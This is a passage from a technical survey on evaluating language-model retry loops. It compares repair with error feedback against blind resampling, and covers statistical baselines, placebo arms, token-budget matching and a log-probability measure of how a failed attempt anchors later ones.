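The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples, picked from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. If one of five samples is correct, six of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 for that task is 0.4.

Estimating $p$ as $c/n$ and computing $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives a result that is too low on average when $k$ is above 1. In the same example, it gives 0.36. In a feedback experiment, this bias makes blind resampling look weaker than it is, and the feedback correspondingly better.

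The blind recovery rate within $k-1$ retries follows directly:

$$R_{k-1}=\frac{\text{pass@}k-\text{pass@}1}{1-\text{pass@}1}.$$

In the two-group example, pass@1 is 45% and pass@2 is 57.5%, which again gives 22.7%.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the samples is correct, so the score is achievable in practice only if there is a way to pick out the correct one. With Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing code, Chen and colleagues solved 77.5% of HumanEval when they chose among 100 samples by running the tests, but 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. Pass@k is the right baseline for a retry loop with a verifier, but it overstates what users without one would get.

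### Giving both arms the same conditions

If the feedback arm stops at its first success, the blind arm needs the same verifier and the same stopping rule. Otherwise the measured gain from feedback includes the verifier's contribution, which was large in the Game of 24 experiment by Stechly and colleagues.

Three well-known coding agents lost their apparent advantage once simpler methods could use the tests too. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran the agents, including Reflexion, on HumanEval. All three used the example tests that came with each problem to decide when to revise. A simpler method called GPT-4 up to five times, gradually raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5, and stopped when those tests passed. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best agent. Reflexion cost over 50% more than this method, and the most expensive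 agent cost over 50 times more.

**Temperature.** At temperature 0, blind resampling mostly repeats the first answer, apart from small variations caused by server load. A retry with feedback can produce a different answer even if the failure message is useless, because the message changes the prompt. A comparison at temperature 0 therefore gives the feedback arm new draws but gives the blind arm very few.

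The best temperature also rises with the number of attempts. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, since variety helps when only one sample has to succeed. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, saw a similar pattern in blind retries. At temperature 1.0, GPT-4o-mini solved every Game of 24 puzzle in the test set using half the available money. A sensible default is to run both arms at the same temperature, well above zero.

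**The control's prompt.** Asking for another answer in the same conversation isn't blind resampling, because the first answer stays in the context. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* 

A 2026 paper found that, on 30 competition math problems, independent samples did better than a series of answers in one conversation, where each new request was just "Please re-answer." An evaluator who uses such a request as the no-feedback arm is therefore comparing feedback against a weaker baseline than independent sampling.

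The arms with and without feedback can be given the same budget in attempts, output tokens or total cost. Counting attempts ignores the explanation a model may write before its repair. Counting output tokens includes that explanation but ignores the longer prompt, which contains the failed answer and the feedback. Total cost includes both, but it depends on current prices.

Which retry method does better can depend on whether the comparison counts attempts or tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a condition that added written reflection scored 0.8 points above blind resampling at equal attempts, a difference too small to be significant. But it used 2.5 times as many output tokens to reach about the same score.

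Counting a whole chain of repairs as one attempt is even worse. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis et al., 2024) avoids this with a measure called pass n@k, which allows $k$ generated programs in total but only $n$ final submissions. With Llama 3.1 70B, pass@10 kept rising as the chains got longer, because the extra programs weren't counted. When the budget was fixed at 100 programs and 10 submissions, chains of more than three turns were an inefficient use of the programs.

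A result at one response budget may not hold at another, so it is better to report success rates across the whole range of budgets. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent attempts with pairs in which the second attempt follows a failed first one. On competition mathematics with a small Qwen3 model, independent attempts did slightly better when the budget was only a few responses. At the largest budgets, the pairs did better, and 2,048 independent attempts used about 1.7 times as many responses as the pairs needed to reach the same success rate.

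### What matched comparisons have found

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) made an early comparison between repairing failed programs and sampling new ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama wrote Python programs for HumanEval and for APPS, a harder set. In the repair arm, after a failure, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. The control arm generated as many fresh samples as the repair arm generated first drafts and repairs combined. Both arms ran at temperature 0.8 and had access to all the tests.

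The result depended on how the budget was split between first drafts and repairs. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten first drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh samples. Two first drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh samples. GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS even with many first drafts. Repair beat fresh samples in some settings, usually by a small margin, and having varied first drafts helped more than repairing a few drafts many times. An ordinary retry loop starts from a single draft, so it is closer to the two-draft setup, which did worse than fresh samples.

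Olausson and colleagues also counted tokens instead of programs, and the main trends held. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the loop processed drafts one at a time.

Their results by difficulty show that a recovery rate can mislead without a baseline. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory APPS problems and 8.6% of the time on competition problems, but fresh samples also succeed more often on easy tasks. Relative to fresh sampling, GPT-4 tended to gain more from repair on the harder problems.

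Repair did no better partly because the explanations were poor. In a separate test, 16 people explained what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then attempted repairs using either their explanations or its own. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human explanations in 7 of 80. Both conditions used the same failed programs and the same number of repairs, so extra attempts can't account for the gap.

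Zheng and colleagues found that whether feedback worked better than fresh samples depended on the model. With three programs and one submission per problem, GPT-4o solved 27.6% of competition programming problems using fresh samples and 23.1% using feedback, while Llama 3.1 405B solved 32.9% using fresh samples and 35.4% using feedback. Prompts that asked for explicit reasoning raised GPT-4o's feedback score to 31.5%, but similar prompts also raised its fresh-sample score to 29.0%. Comparing 31.5% with the original 27.6% would therefore overstate the benefit of feedback, because some of the difference comes from better prompts.

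Potamitis and Arora gave four prompting methods the same dollar budget and let each retry the problems it had failed until the budget ran out. Reflexion carried notes about its failures into the next attempt, while chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, started again without such notes. Chain-of-thought solved more problems this way than Reflexion did with feedback on Game of 24, HumanEval and HotPotQA.

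The budgets were small, but Potamitis and Arora expected Reflexion to overtake the other method on HumanEval with a larger one. On HotPotQA, the only way to know when to stop retrying was to check the hidden answer key. Both methods had that advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a user without the key could not obtain either score.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, returned to the question with seven newer models. Each had up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem and saw the error after each failure. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points. The score counted a problem as solved once any attempt had passed, so it could not have fallen, and the improvement alone is weak evidence that feedback helped. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five fresh samples per problem. The last column below estimates what fresh sampling would have cost if it had stopped at the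 first success.

| Model | Repair, up to 5 attempts | 5 fresh samples | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh samples | Estimated tokens, fresh samples with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 66,000 |

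Fresh samples solved more problems for the smallest model, repair solved more for two others, and the two methods tied for Qwen3. Arimbur concluded that error messages are more valuable to more capable models. The evidence for that is thin, because the gaps are only four to six problems out of 164, and three runs of Llama 3.3 70B with the same initial prompt differed by as much as five problems on the first attempt. Repair also ran at temperature 0 and fresh sampling at 0.8, so the two conditions differed in more than feedback, as Arimbur acknowledges.

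The other conclusion, that repair always uses fewer tokens, probably reflects the stopping rule. The repair loop stopped at its first success, but the token totals suggest that the fresh-sample arm drew all five samples even when the first one passed. The last column estimates how many tokens fresh sampling would use if it also stopped at its first success, assuming that first samples failed as often as the repair loop's first attempts. The estimate should be too high, because it counts all five samples for every task whose first sample failed. Even so, it is lower than the repair loop's token use for all four models.

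Arimbur also found that repair fixed about 77% of name errors, such as undefined variables, but only about 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave a wrong result. Messages about name errors may be more useful, but a new attempt may also avoid these errors without feedback. We can't separate the two explanations because there is no data on how often retries without feedback fix each type of error.

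Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, retried tasks that an ordinary feedback loop had failed to solve in six calls. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, four Qwen2.5 models had 1,014 such failures in total. Six fresh samples per task solved 22.4% of them. The loop had evidently failed on some tasks the model could solve because it kept revising a bad first draft.

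A new loop, which showed the model the values its variables took during the failed run, solved 29.5% of the tasks according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 26.7%. That is a real advantage over fresh samples, but the new loop also began with a fresh sample, which passed on 9.5% of the tasks. About a third of the loop's successes therefore came before the model had seen any trace. On LiveCodeBench, which has competition problems and hidden tests, fresh samples solved 29 of 449 failures and the new loop solved 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

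Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites in *VRL-Bench*. They started every arm from the same first attempt, so that no arm began with easier failures, then allowed up to five more attempts. Reflexion beat blind retries in four of six model-benchmark combinations. On a simulated shopping site, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55%, but GLM-4.7-FlashX's fell from 50% to 46%.

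### What the totals can hide

If retrying with feedback beats blind resampling, something in the added context helped. This comparison can't identify which part, because the model sees the failed answer and a verdict on it as well as the feedback. Separating their effects requires more experimental arms, such as one with placebo feedback.

A tie between the two arms is just as ambiguous. In the two-group example, a blind retry recovers 12.5 of the 55 failures. Suppose feedback doubles the success rate on the 45 harder tasks, from 0.1 to 0.2, but on the 10 easier ones the failed answer in the context anchors the model and lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.35. The feedback arm then recovers 9 harder tasks and 3.5 easier ones, which is also 12.5, even though feedback raised the success rate on 45 of the 55 tasks.

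Bai and colleagues checked whether the model solved different tasks with and without its reflections. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, its success rate was 76.1% when it always saw its reflections and 74.6% when it never did. It solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only without them. On HotPotQA, the corresponding numbers were 2 and 3.

Some of that difference would appear even if reflections had no effect, because two blind arms also solve different tasks by luck. In the two-group example, two separate blind retries would each recover 12.5 failures on average, including 5.65 that the other missed. To find out whether feedback helps on some tasks and hurts on others, an evaluator can run the blind arm twice and use the disagreement between the two runs as a baseline. Running both the blind and feedback arms many times on each failed task is better, because it shows how feedback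 changed the success rate on each one.

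## Adding the parts of the feedback one at a time

To find out which parts of the feedback help or hurt, experimenters add them one at a time and give each version of the prompt the same number of attempts.

| Arm | What the model sees | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | The original task | Against a single attempt: the value of more draws |
| Failed answer and verdict | The task, the failed answer and a notice that it was wrong | Against blind resampling: the effect of seeing a failed answer and knowing that it failed |
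| Diagnostic content | The same, plus test output or an error message | Against the verdict alone: the value of information about the error |
| Reflection | The same, plus an instruction to explain the failure first | Against diagnostic content alone: the value of a written diagnosis |

The verdict-only arm is a simple placebo, but a verdict is shorter than real feedback and looks different. A stricter placebo keeps the layout of the real message.

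### Where an apparent 12-point gain came from

Yuvraj Verma ran this sequence in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model attempted the 378 Python problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. It then retried each failed problem under all four arms, up to eight times in each. The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed to the final pass rate.

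| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Extra draws | +18.3 | +18.0 | +11.1 |
| Failed program and verdict | −6.1 | −6.9 | −1.9 |
| Test output | 0.0 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Instruction to reflect | 0.0 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Final pass rate | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

A developer who compared the 1.5B model's first attempts with its results after test feedback would see a rise from 56.6% to 68.8%, and might credit the feedback with 12.2 points. But extra draws alone add 18.3 points. Seeing the failed program takes away 6.1, and the test output adds nothing:

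$$18.3-6.1+0.0=12.2.$$

At 3B and 7B the apparent gains from feedback are 13.7 and 10.1 points, which are also smaller than the gains from blind resampling.

The loss from seeing the failed program was statistically clear at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. Test output made no detectable difference at any size, even though it had an unfair advantage. The failing inputs in the feedback came from the same tests that decided the final score.

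Verma attributed the loss to anchoring and measured it by scoring the similarity of the code in consecutive attempts, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model could see its failed program. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt (similarity above 0.95), compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries.

Similarity to the failed program explains only some of the differences in pass rate between arms. Reflection made retries less similar to that program than test output alone did, and at 3B and 7B it had the highest pass rate of the three arms that showed the program. But at those sizes test output had a higher pass rate than a bare verdict, even though its retries were slightly more similar to the failed program.

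A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. To check this, Verma put two solved examples from other tasks before the first attempt and found no significant change. This is evidence against prompt length as the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a small benefit from the correct examples could have offset a small harm from the extra length.

The loss also appeared in a second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, where showing the failed program with a verdict lowered the score by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 at 6.7B. The 1.5B Qwen model did about as badly when its weights were stored at a higher precision, so low precision didn't cause the loss.

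Across six configurations, the penalty was larger for models with lower first-attempt scores, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concluded that anchoring does more harm when the first attempt is worse. But part of the correlation arises because a weaker model has more failed problems to retry. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed 80% of the problems at first and Qwen 3B failed 40%, but the penalty was about 17% of the failed problems for both. The share was lower for the two strongest models, at about 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 6% for Qwen 7B. Anchoring may therefore do less harm in better models, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the correlation of 0.96 makes it look.

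### A stricter placebo

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used harder tasks and a placebo that looked like the real feedback. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. İşcan selected 290 pairs of a model and a programming problem for which all eight earlier samples had failed the public tests. Each arm then had four attempts, and a program had to pass both the public tests and a set of hidden ones.

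The real feedback listed up to six inputs that the failed program got wrong, with the expected outputs. The placebo listed the same number of generic requirements, such as returning the same result for the same inputs.

| Arm | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 26 |
| Notice of failure, without the failed program | 23 |
| Test facts, without the failed program | 15 |
| Failed program and verdict | 8 |
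| Failed program and generic requirements | 11 |
| Failed program and test facts | 26 |

With the same failed program in the prompt, test facts led to 15 more solutions than generic requirements. The layout of the message can't explain this difference, so the content of the feedback mattered. But the facts only brought the total back to the level of blind resampling, in effect making up for the harm from showing the failed program.

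The notice of failure wasn't the main source of that harm, since the model solved nearly as many tasks when it saw the notice without the program. The failed program may have caused it, but so may the length of the prompt, which averaged 1,290 characters with the program and 478 with only the notice.

### Testing paired outcomes

Every arm attempts the same tasks, so an evaluator can compare the arms task by task. With the failed program in the prompt, İşcan's models solved 26 tasks when they also saw test facts and 8 when they didn't. They solved 5 tasks in both arms and 261 in neither. The other 24 tasks are discordant, meaning the arms had different results. The models solved 21 of these only with the facts and 3 only without them.

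McNemar's test uses just the discordant tasks. If the facts made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either arm, like a coin toss. The chance of 21 or more out of 24 favouring the facts would be

$$p=\sum_{k=21}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{24}=\frac{2325}{16{,}777{,}216}\approx 0.00014.$$

This is a one-sided test, which is reasonable here because İşcan had specified the expected direction beforehand. A two-sided test would double the value.

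İşcan made three such comparisons, and running several tests raises the risk of at least one false positive. Holm's correction limits this risk by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with its own threshold. With three tests and an overall error rate of 5%, the thresholds are 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, in that order. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that result and all later ones count as non-significant.

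| Comparison | Solved only by the first arm | Solved only by the second arm | p | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with facts vs program alone | 21 | 3 | 0.00014 | 0.0167 |
| Blind resampling vs program alone | 25 | 7 | 0.0011 | 0.025 |
| Program with facts vs program with generic requirements | 22 | 7 | 0.0041 | 0.05 |

All three pass. However, McNemar's test treats the 290 cases as independent, although they come from only 202 problems, some of which appear under more than one model. İşcan therefore also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole problems. Adding facts to the failed program had an advantage of 6.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 9.6.

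### A tie does not show that two arms are equivalent

Blind resampling and the arm with the failed program and facts each solved 26 tasks, but only six of these were the same. Two blind arms would also differ by chance in which tasks they solved.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. Since each arm solved only 9% of the tasks, the data are compatible with retries with feedback solving anywhere from about half to about one and a half times as many tasks as blind resampling.

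To claim that two arms are equivalent, an evaluator should choose in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, then check that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. With a limit of 2 percentage points and İşcan's rate of discordant results, this would require about 1,300 tasks, even if the arms tied exactly.

A non-significant result from a small study is even less informative. Before the experiment, İşcan calculated that if the true effects were half as large as expected, the main tests would detect them only 16% to 38% of the time.

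### Why the two studies disagree about test output

Verma found no detectable benefit from test output, while İşcan found a clear one. Several differences between the experiments might explain this:

- **Task selection.** Verma retried every problem a model had failed once, including many it could solve with another draw. At 1.5B, blind resampling solved 42% of them, compared with 9% of İşcan's tasks. Feedback has less to add when a new draw would probably have succeeded anyway.
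- **Model size.** İşcan's models were smaller on the whole, but both studies included Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. In İşcan's study, that model accounted for only 3 of the 15 extra tasks solved with facts rather than the placebo. The numbers are too small to show whether size mattered.
- **Hidden tests.** Verma's feedback quoted the scoring tests, which should have made test output look more useful, so this can't explain the lack of benefit. In İşcan's study, hidden tests affected the comparison with blind resampling. On public tests alone, blind resampling led by 42 tasks to 35, but more of its programs then failed the hidden tests.
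- **Placebo design.** The stricter placebo doesn't explain the difference either. İşcan's facts also beat a bare verdict, which is closer to Verma's control, and by an even larger margin of 18 tasks. The facts themselves may have been more useful, since İşcan's prompt presented up to six of them as requirements for the new program.

The results may also be closer than they look. In Verma's experiment, the 3B model solved ten more problems with test output than with a bare verdict, or 6.6% of the problems it had failed. İşcan's 15 extra solutions over the placebo are 5.2% of the 290 cases. Verma's result was not significant, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the size İşcan found.

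İşcan's result was also unstable. On 60 other cases, the placebo produced two more solutions than the facts. In a later run on 69 cases where the models had come closer to a correct program, the facts produced only one more solution than the placebo. İşcan's next study, *Form, Not Content?*, didn't confirm an advantage for content.

### The value of a part depends on what is already there

Adding the parts of the feedback one at a time gives an estimate of each part's effect, but the estimate can depend on the order in which they are added. In İşcan's experiment, adding the failed program first reduced the number of solutions from 26 to 8, and adding the facts then raised it back to 26. If the facts are added first, they reduce the number to 15, and the failed program then raises it to 26. The facts therefore appear to add 18 solutions in the first order and remove 11 in the second. The drop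 of 11 could be due to chance, and the prompts with the failed program also included an instruction to correct it, so these results are only suggestive.

Li and Li (2026) provide a cleaner example in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. They asked Qwen3.6-27B to prove 167 difficult theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each theorem came with one failed proof, which stayed the same throughout, and the model had four attempts for each version of the prompt. Every version in this table told the model that an earlier proof had failed.

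| | No error message | Correct error message |
|---|---|---|
| Failed proof hidden | 33 solved | 41 solved |
| Failed proof shown | 18 solved | 40 solved |

Adding the failed proof first reduces the number of theorems proved by 15, and then adding the error message raises it by 22. In the other order, the error message raises it by 8, and the failed proof then reduces it by 1. Both orders give a net gain of 7. Averaged over the two orders, the error message adds 15 theorems and the failed proof removes 8, but neither average is the effect of adding that part to an actual prompt, so it is better to report all four results.

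Li and Li replaced the correct error message with one from a different theorem to test whether its content mattered. When the model could see the failed proof, it solved 40 theorems with the correct message and 26 or 27 with a wrong one, depending on how they chose the wrong message. Without the failed proof, it solved 41 with the correct message and 39 or 47 with a wrong one, so the correct message had no clear advantage. The diagnostic content seems to have helped the model deal with a bad proof already in its context.

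The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Li and Li removed the instruction to produce a correct, complete proof, adding the error message in the failed-proof arm helped the model solve only 5 more theorems, instead of 22. When the prompt included that instruction but didn't mention a failure, the model solved 45 theorems, more than in any cell of the table.

Verma's figure of 0.0 therefore measures only how much test output adds when the failed program is already in the prompt. Testing whether the output would help by itself requires another arm that leaves the program out of the prompt.

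### Useful advice can look like learning from an error

Hiding the failed program did allow feedback to beat blind resampling in a robotics experiment. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm to lift and stack cubes. After a failure, fixed rules labelled the problem and selected advice, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. The simulator then reset the scene, and the model wrote a new program.

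Within five retries, the model recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures with this advice, 86.1% with advice from a different kind of failure in the same task, and 68.3% with blind resampling. Since the advice helped even when it didn't match the error, the gain over blind resampling alone doesn't show that the model used information about its mistake. The 95% interval for the difference in recovery (matched minus mismatched advice) runs from −6.3 to +4.8 percentage points, so a modest benefit from matching is still possible.

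Advice that doesn't depend on the error can be given before the first attempt. In a separate test, Aphale and Singh put a fixed piece of advice in the first prompt, and first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, 92.4% of tasks had succeeded, compared with 89.6% when advice came only after a failure. The prompt's general instruction also changed, so the advice may not have caused all of the improvement.

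Placebos aren't always neutral either. In an earlier version of the experiment, generic instructions about as long as the real advice lowered recovery by 29.8 points relative to blind resampling. Feedback could beat such a placebo by 20 points and still be worse than blind resampling, so a placebo arm can't replace a blind resampling arm.

Feedback on the model's own output can also beat independent restarts in some settings. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) measured success by verified coverage. On randomly generated grids, verifier feedback raised coverage by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts. On another group of problems, restarts closed most of the gap between a single attempt and the full method.

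### Using test results to choose where to edit

Diagnostic content can also determine which part of a program the model is allowed to change. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this with larger models, of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Each failed program went through three arms:

- **Blind resampling:** the model wrote a complete new program from the original task.
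- **Localized editing:** the model replaced only the lines that the tests made most suspicious.
- **Random-location placebo:** the model replaced the same number of lines of code somewhere else in the program.

The suspicion score compares how often failing and passing tests run each line. If $N_f$ tests fail, and line $\ell$ runs in $n_f(\ell)$ failing tests and $n_p(\ell)$ passing ones, its score is

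$$s(\ell)=\frac{n_f(\ell)}{\sqrt{N_f\,[n_f(\ell)+n_p(\ell)]}}.$$

Suppose four tests fail. A line that runs in all four and in no passing tests has a score of 1. If it also runs in 12 passing tests, its score falls to 0.5.

The public tests identified a usable location for this method in only 44 of the 488 failed programs from the three main models, partly because 212 of the programs passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. Jha therefore also used some of the hidden tests to choose locations, which raised the number to 177. A real coding assistant wouldn't have these tests, so the results below give localized editing an unrealistic advantage.

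Each arm had 16 attempts per program. Localized editing solved 11 tasks that the random-location placebo didn't, and the reverse was true of one task. The difference was significant for the three models combined but not for any one of them. This is some evidence that the location was useful, but it isn't conclusive.

Localized editing did much worse than blind resampling. Blind resampling solved 40 tasks that localized editing missed, and the reverse happened on only 3. About 4.4% of localized attempts succeeded, compared with 10.1% of blind ones. The gap was clear in both Qwen models but not in Gemma-4-26B. Jha then added Mistral-Small-24B, where blind resampling solved 25 tasks that localized editing missed and the reverse never happened.

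A localized edit used 21.7 output tokens on average and a whole program 371.1, so comparing equal numbers of attempts puts localized editing at a disadvantage. Comparing by output tokens instead didn't change the result much. Sixteen localized attempts used slightly fewer tokens than one new program and solved 6.8% of the tasks, while one new program solved 10.1%. Localized editing did better only when the budget was too small for a complete program. Counting only output tokens favours localized editing, because its prompts include the whole failed program.

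In 48.9% of the localized editing attempts, the model wrote back exactly the lines that Jha had removed. Excluding attempts that left the program unchanged narrowed the gap to 8.5% against 11.3%, and letting the model edit a wider section didn't close it either. The information from the tests may have helped, but any benefit was smaller than the harm from restricting the model to one part of a bad program. The experiment didn't test a prompt that identifies the suspicious lines and lets the model rewrite everything.

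### Faults in the test code

Errors in the code that runs an experiment can create or hide differences between arms. Verma, İşcan and Jha all found such errors before finalising their results:

- **Identical retries.** At temperature 0, Verma's models returned the same program each time.
- **Broken edits.** Jha's code missed the marker that should have ended an edit. The model kept writing, and 13.4% of localized attempts became invalid programs. Fixing this and removing the surplus text reduced the share to 2.5%.
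- **Cut-off answers.** An output limit truncated many long programs, and Jha's scorer counted them as ordinary failures. This affected 78 of 160 answers from one model and 70 of 160 from another on one benchmark.
- **Time limits.** A correct solution to one problem took about 5.1 seconds on Jha's computer, but the limit was five seconds. Whether it passed depended on how busy the computer was.
- **A weak placebo.** Some of Jha's random edits initially fell in comments, where they couldn't change what the program did. This would have made the suspicious locations look better than they were.
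- **Merged results.** İşcan's earlier analysis code identified cases by problem alone, without the model. It merged 290 cases into 202 until a check caught the mistake.

A fault that affects one arm more than another can easily look like an effect of feedback. Evaluators can catch many of these faults by reading a sample of failures from each arm and comparing the rates of invalid, truncated and unchanged programs.

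## Measuring how the failed attempt pulls the model back

Verma's and İşcan's models solved fewer tasks when they could see their failed program, but success rates can't explain why. Verma's similarity scores suggest copying, though they cover only the answers that the models sampled.

Token probabilities give a more direct measurement. A language model assigns a probability to any string, including one it never writes, so an experimenter can compare the probability of the failed answer before and after adding that answer to the context.

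### Corrective gain

*Feedback That Backfires* introduces a quantity for this comparison called corrective gain. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $y$ the failed answer and $f$ the feedback message. The corrective gain is

$$G=\log p(y\mid C)-\log p(y\mid C,y,f).$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gain is positive if recording the failure made the model less likely to repeat the answer, as the feedback is meant to do, and negative if it made a repeat more likely. Gains are measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

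A failure record contains both the failed answer and a message about it. To separate their effects, the experimenter replaces the message with a neutral reply $n$, such as "Call recorded.", which indicates neither success nor failure. Adding and subtracting $\log p(y\mid C,y,n)$ then splits the change into two terms:

$$-G=\underbrace{\log p(y\mid C,y,n)-\log p(y\mid C)}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{\log p(y\mid C,y,f)-\log p(y\mid C,y,n)}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

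The copying term is the effect of having the failed answer in the context. The meaning term is the additional effect of telling the model that the answer failed.

Suppose an agent needs the tool `find_contact` but calls `find_contacts`, and the call fails. The model gives the failed call a probability of 0.02 before the attempt, 0.40 after the call and a neutral reply, and 0.30 after the call and a real error message. The copying term is $\log(0.40/0.02)=3.00$ and the meaning term is $\log(0.30/0.40)=-0.29$, so $G=-2.71$. The error message makes the failed call less likely than the neutral reply does, but having the call in the context had already made it 20 times as likely, so it is still 15 times as likely as before the attempt.

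### What small models did

Esmail Gumaan, who proposed the measure, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan created each failed call by putting a mistake, such as a missing argument, into a correct call. All the models scored calls from the same set, so differences between the models' own mistakes couldn't distort the comparison.

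The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats per call, or about −1 nat per token. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small and positive, so the error messages made the models slightly more likely to repeat the failed attempt, perhaps because they named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on faulty Python programs with real interpreter errors, the meaning term was slightly negative, so the messages pushed the models away from the failed program, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large.

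The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But the failed call's log-probability rose by about 13 nats more than the correct call's.

A large rise in probability doesn't always change what a model writes. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the call, although its probability rose for them too.

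### Which remedies reduced repetition

Shortening the error message to a category name or adding a hint about the right argument had no clear effect on the log-probability of repeating the failed call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls raised it by only 0.07 nats. Quoting the failed call in the error message added 0.7 nats, and a second failure of the same call added 3.3.

Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure lowered the log-probability by 13.2 nats. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call.

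Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own calls on 24 tasks, with up to six steps per task and greedy decoding. In the table, a ban means the decoder blocks any string that has already failed.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error stay in context | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Same, plus "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
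| Description replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Call and error stay, plus ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description plus ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The remedies that clearly reduced repetition didn't increase the number of tasks solved. One reason is that in 18% of its actions the model wrote ordinary prose instead of a call, and changing the record of failures doesn't fix that. The instruction not to repeat had no statistically clear effect on repetition, but the model solved four more tasks with it. An evaluator therefore can't use the repeat rate to judge whether a remedy improves success.

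### Why deletion did badly here and well elsewhere

Deleting the failed step led to more repetition than any other remedy. But retrying from the original context is blind resampling, which had the highest pass rate for Verma's two smaller models.

The decoding method explains most of this conflict. Greedy decoding nearly always gives the same answer in the same context, so when the failed call is deleted, the model nearly always makes it again. If a run first fails on its second step and then repeats that call until the end, four of its five failed calls are repeats, or 80%. The measured rate is about the rate expected if the model got stuck after every failure.

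Sampling changes the result. At temperature 1, a retry from the original context repeats the failed answer with probability $p(y\mid C)$. With the failure record in the context, the probability is

$$p(y\mid C,y,f)=e^{-G}\,p(y\mid C).$$

The clean retry therefore repeats the failed answer less often whenever the gain is negative. In the `find_contacts` example, it repeats it 2% of the time, compared with 30% when the model sees the record. The measurements that make deletion look bad under greedy decoding also imply that it would reduce repetition under sampling, at least for the calls Gumaan scored. Gumaan notes that sampling would supply the missing variation, but did not test this.

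Low temperatures fall between these cases. Suppose the failed answer depends on a choice between two tokens, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1. A clean retry makes the same mistake 60% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.2, and every time at 0. So a result from greedy decoding doesn't show whether a system that samples should clear its context.

### Mistakes that the model was likely to make

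None of the six models would have written the scored calls under greedy decoding before the attempt, whereas in a real retry loop the model wrote the failed answer itself. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires in Games* that this difference can reverse the effect.

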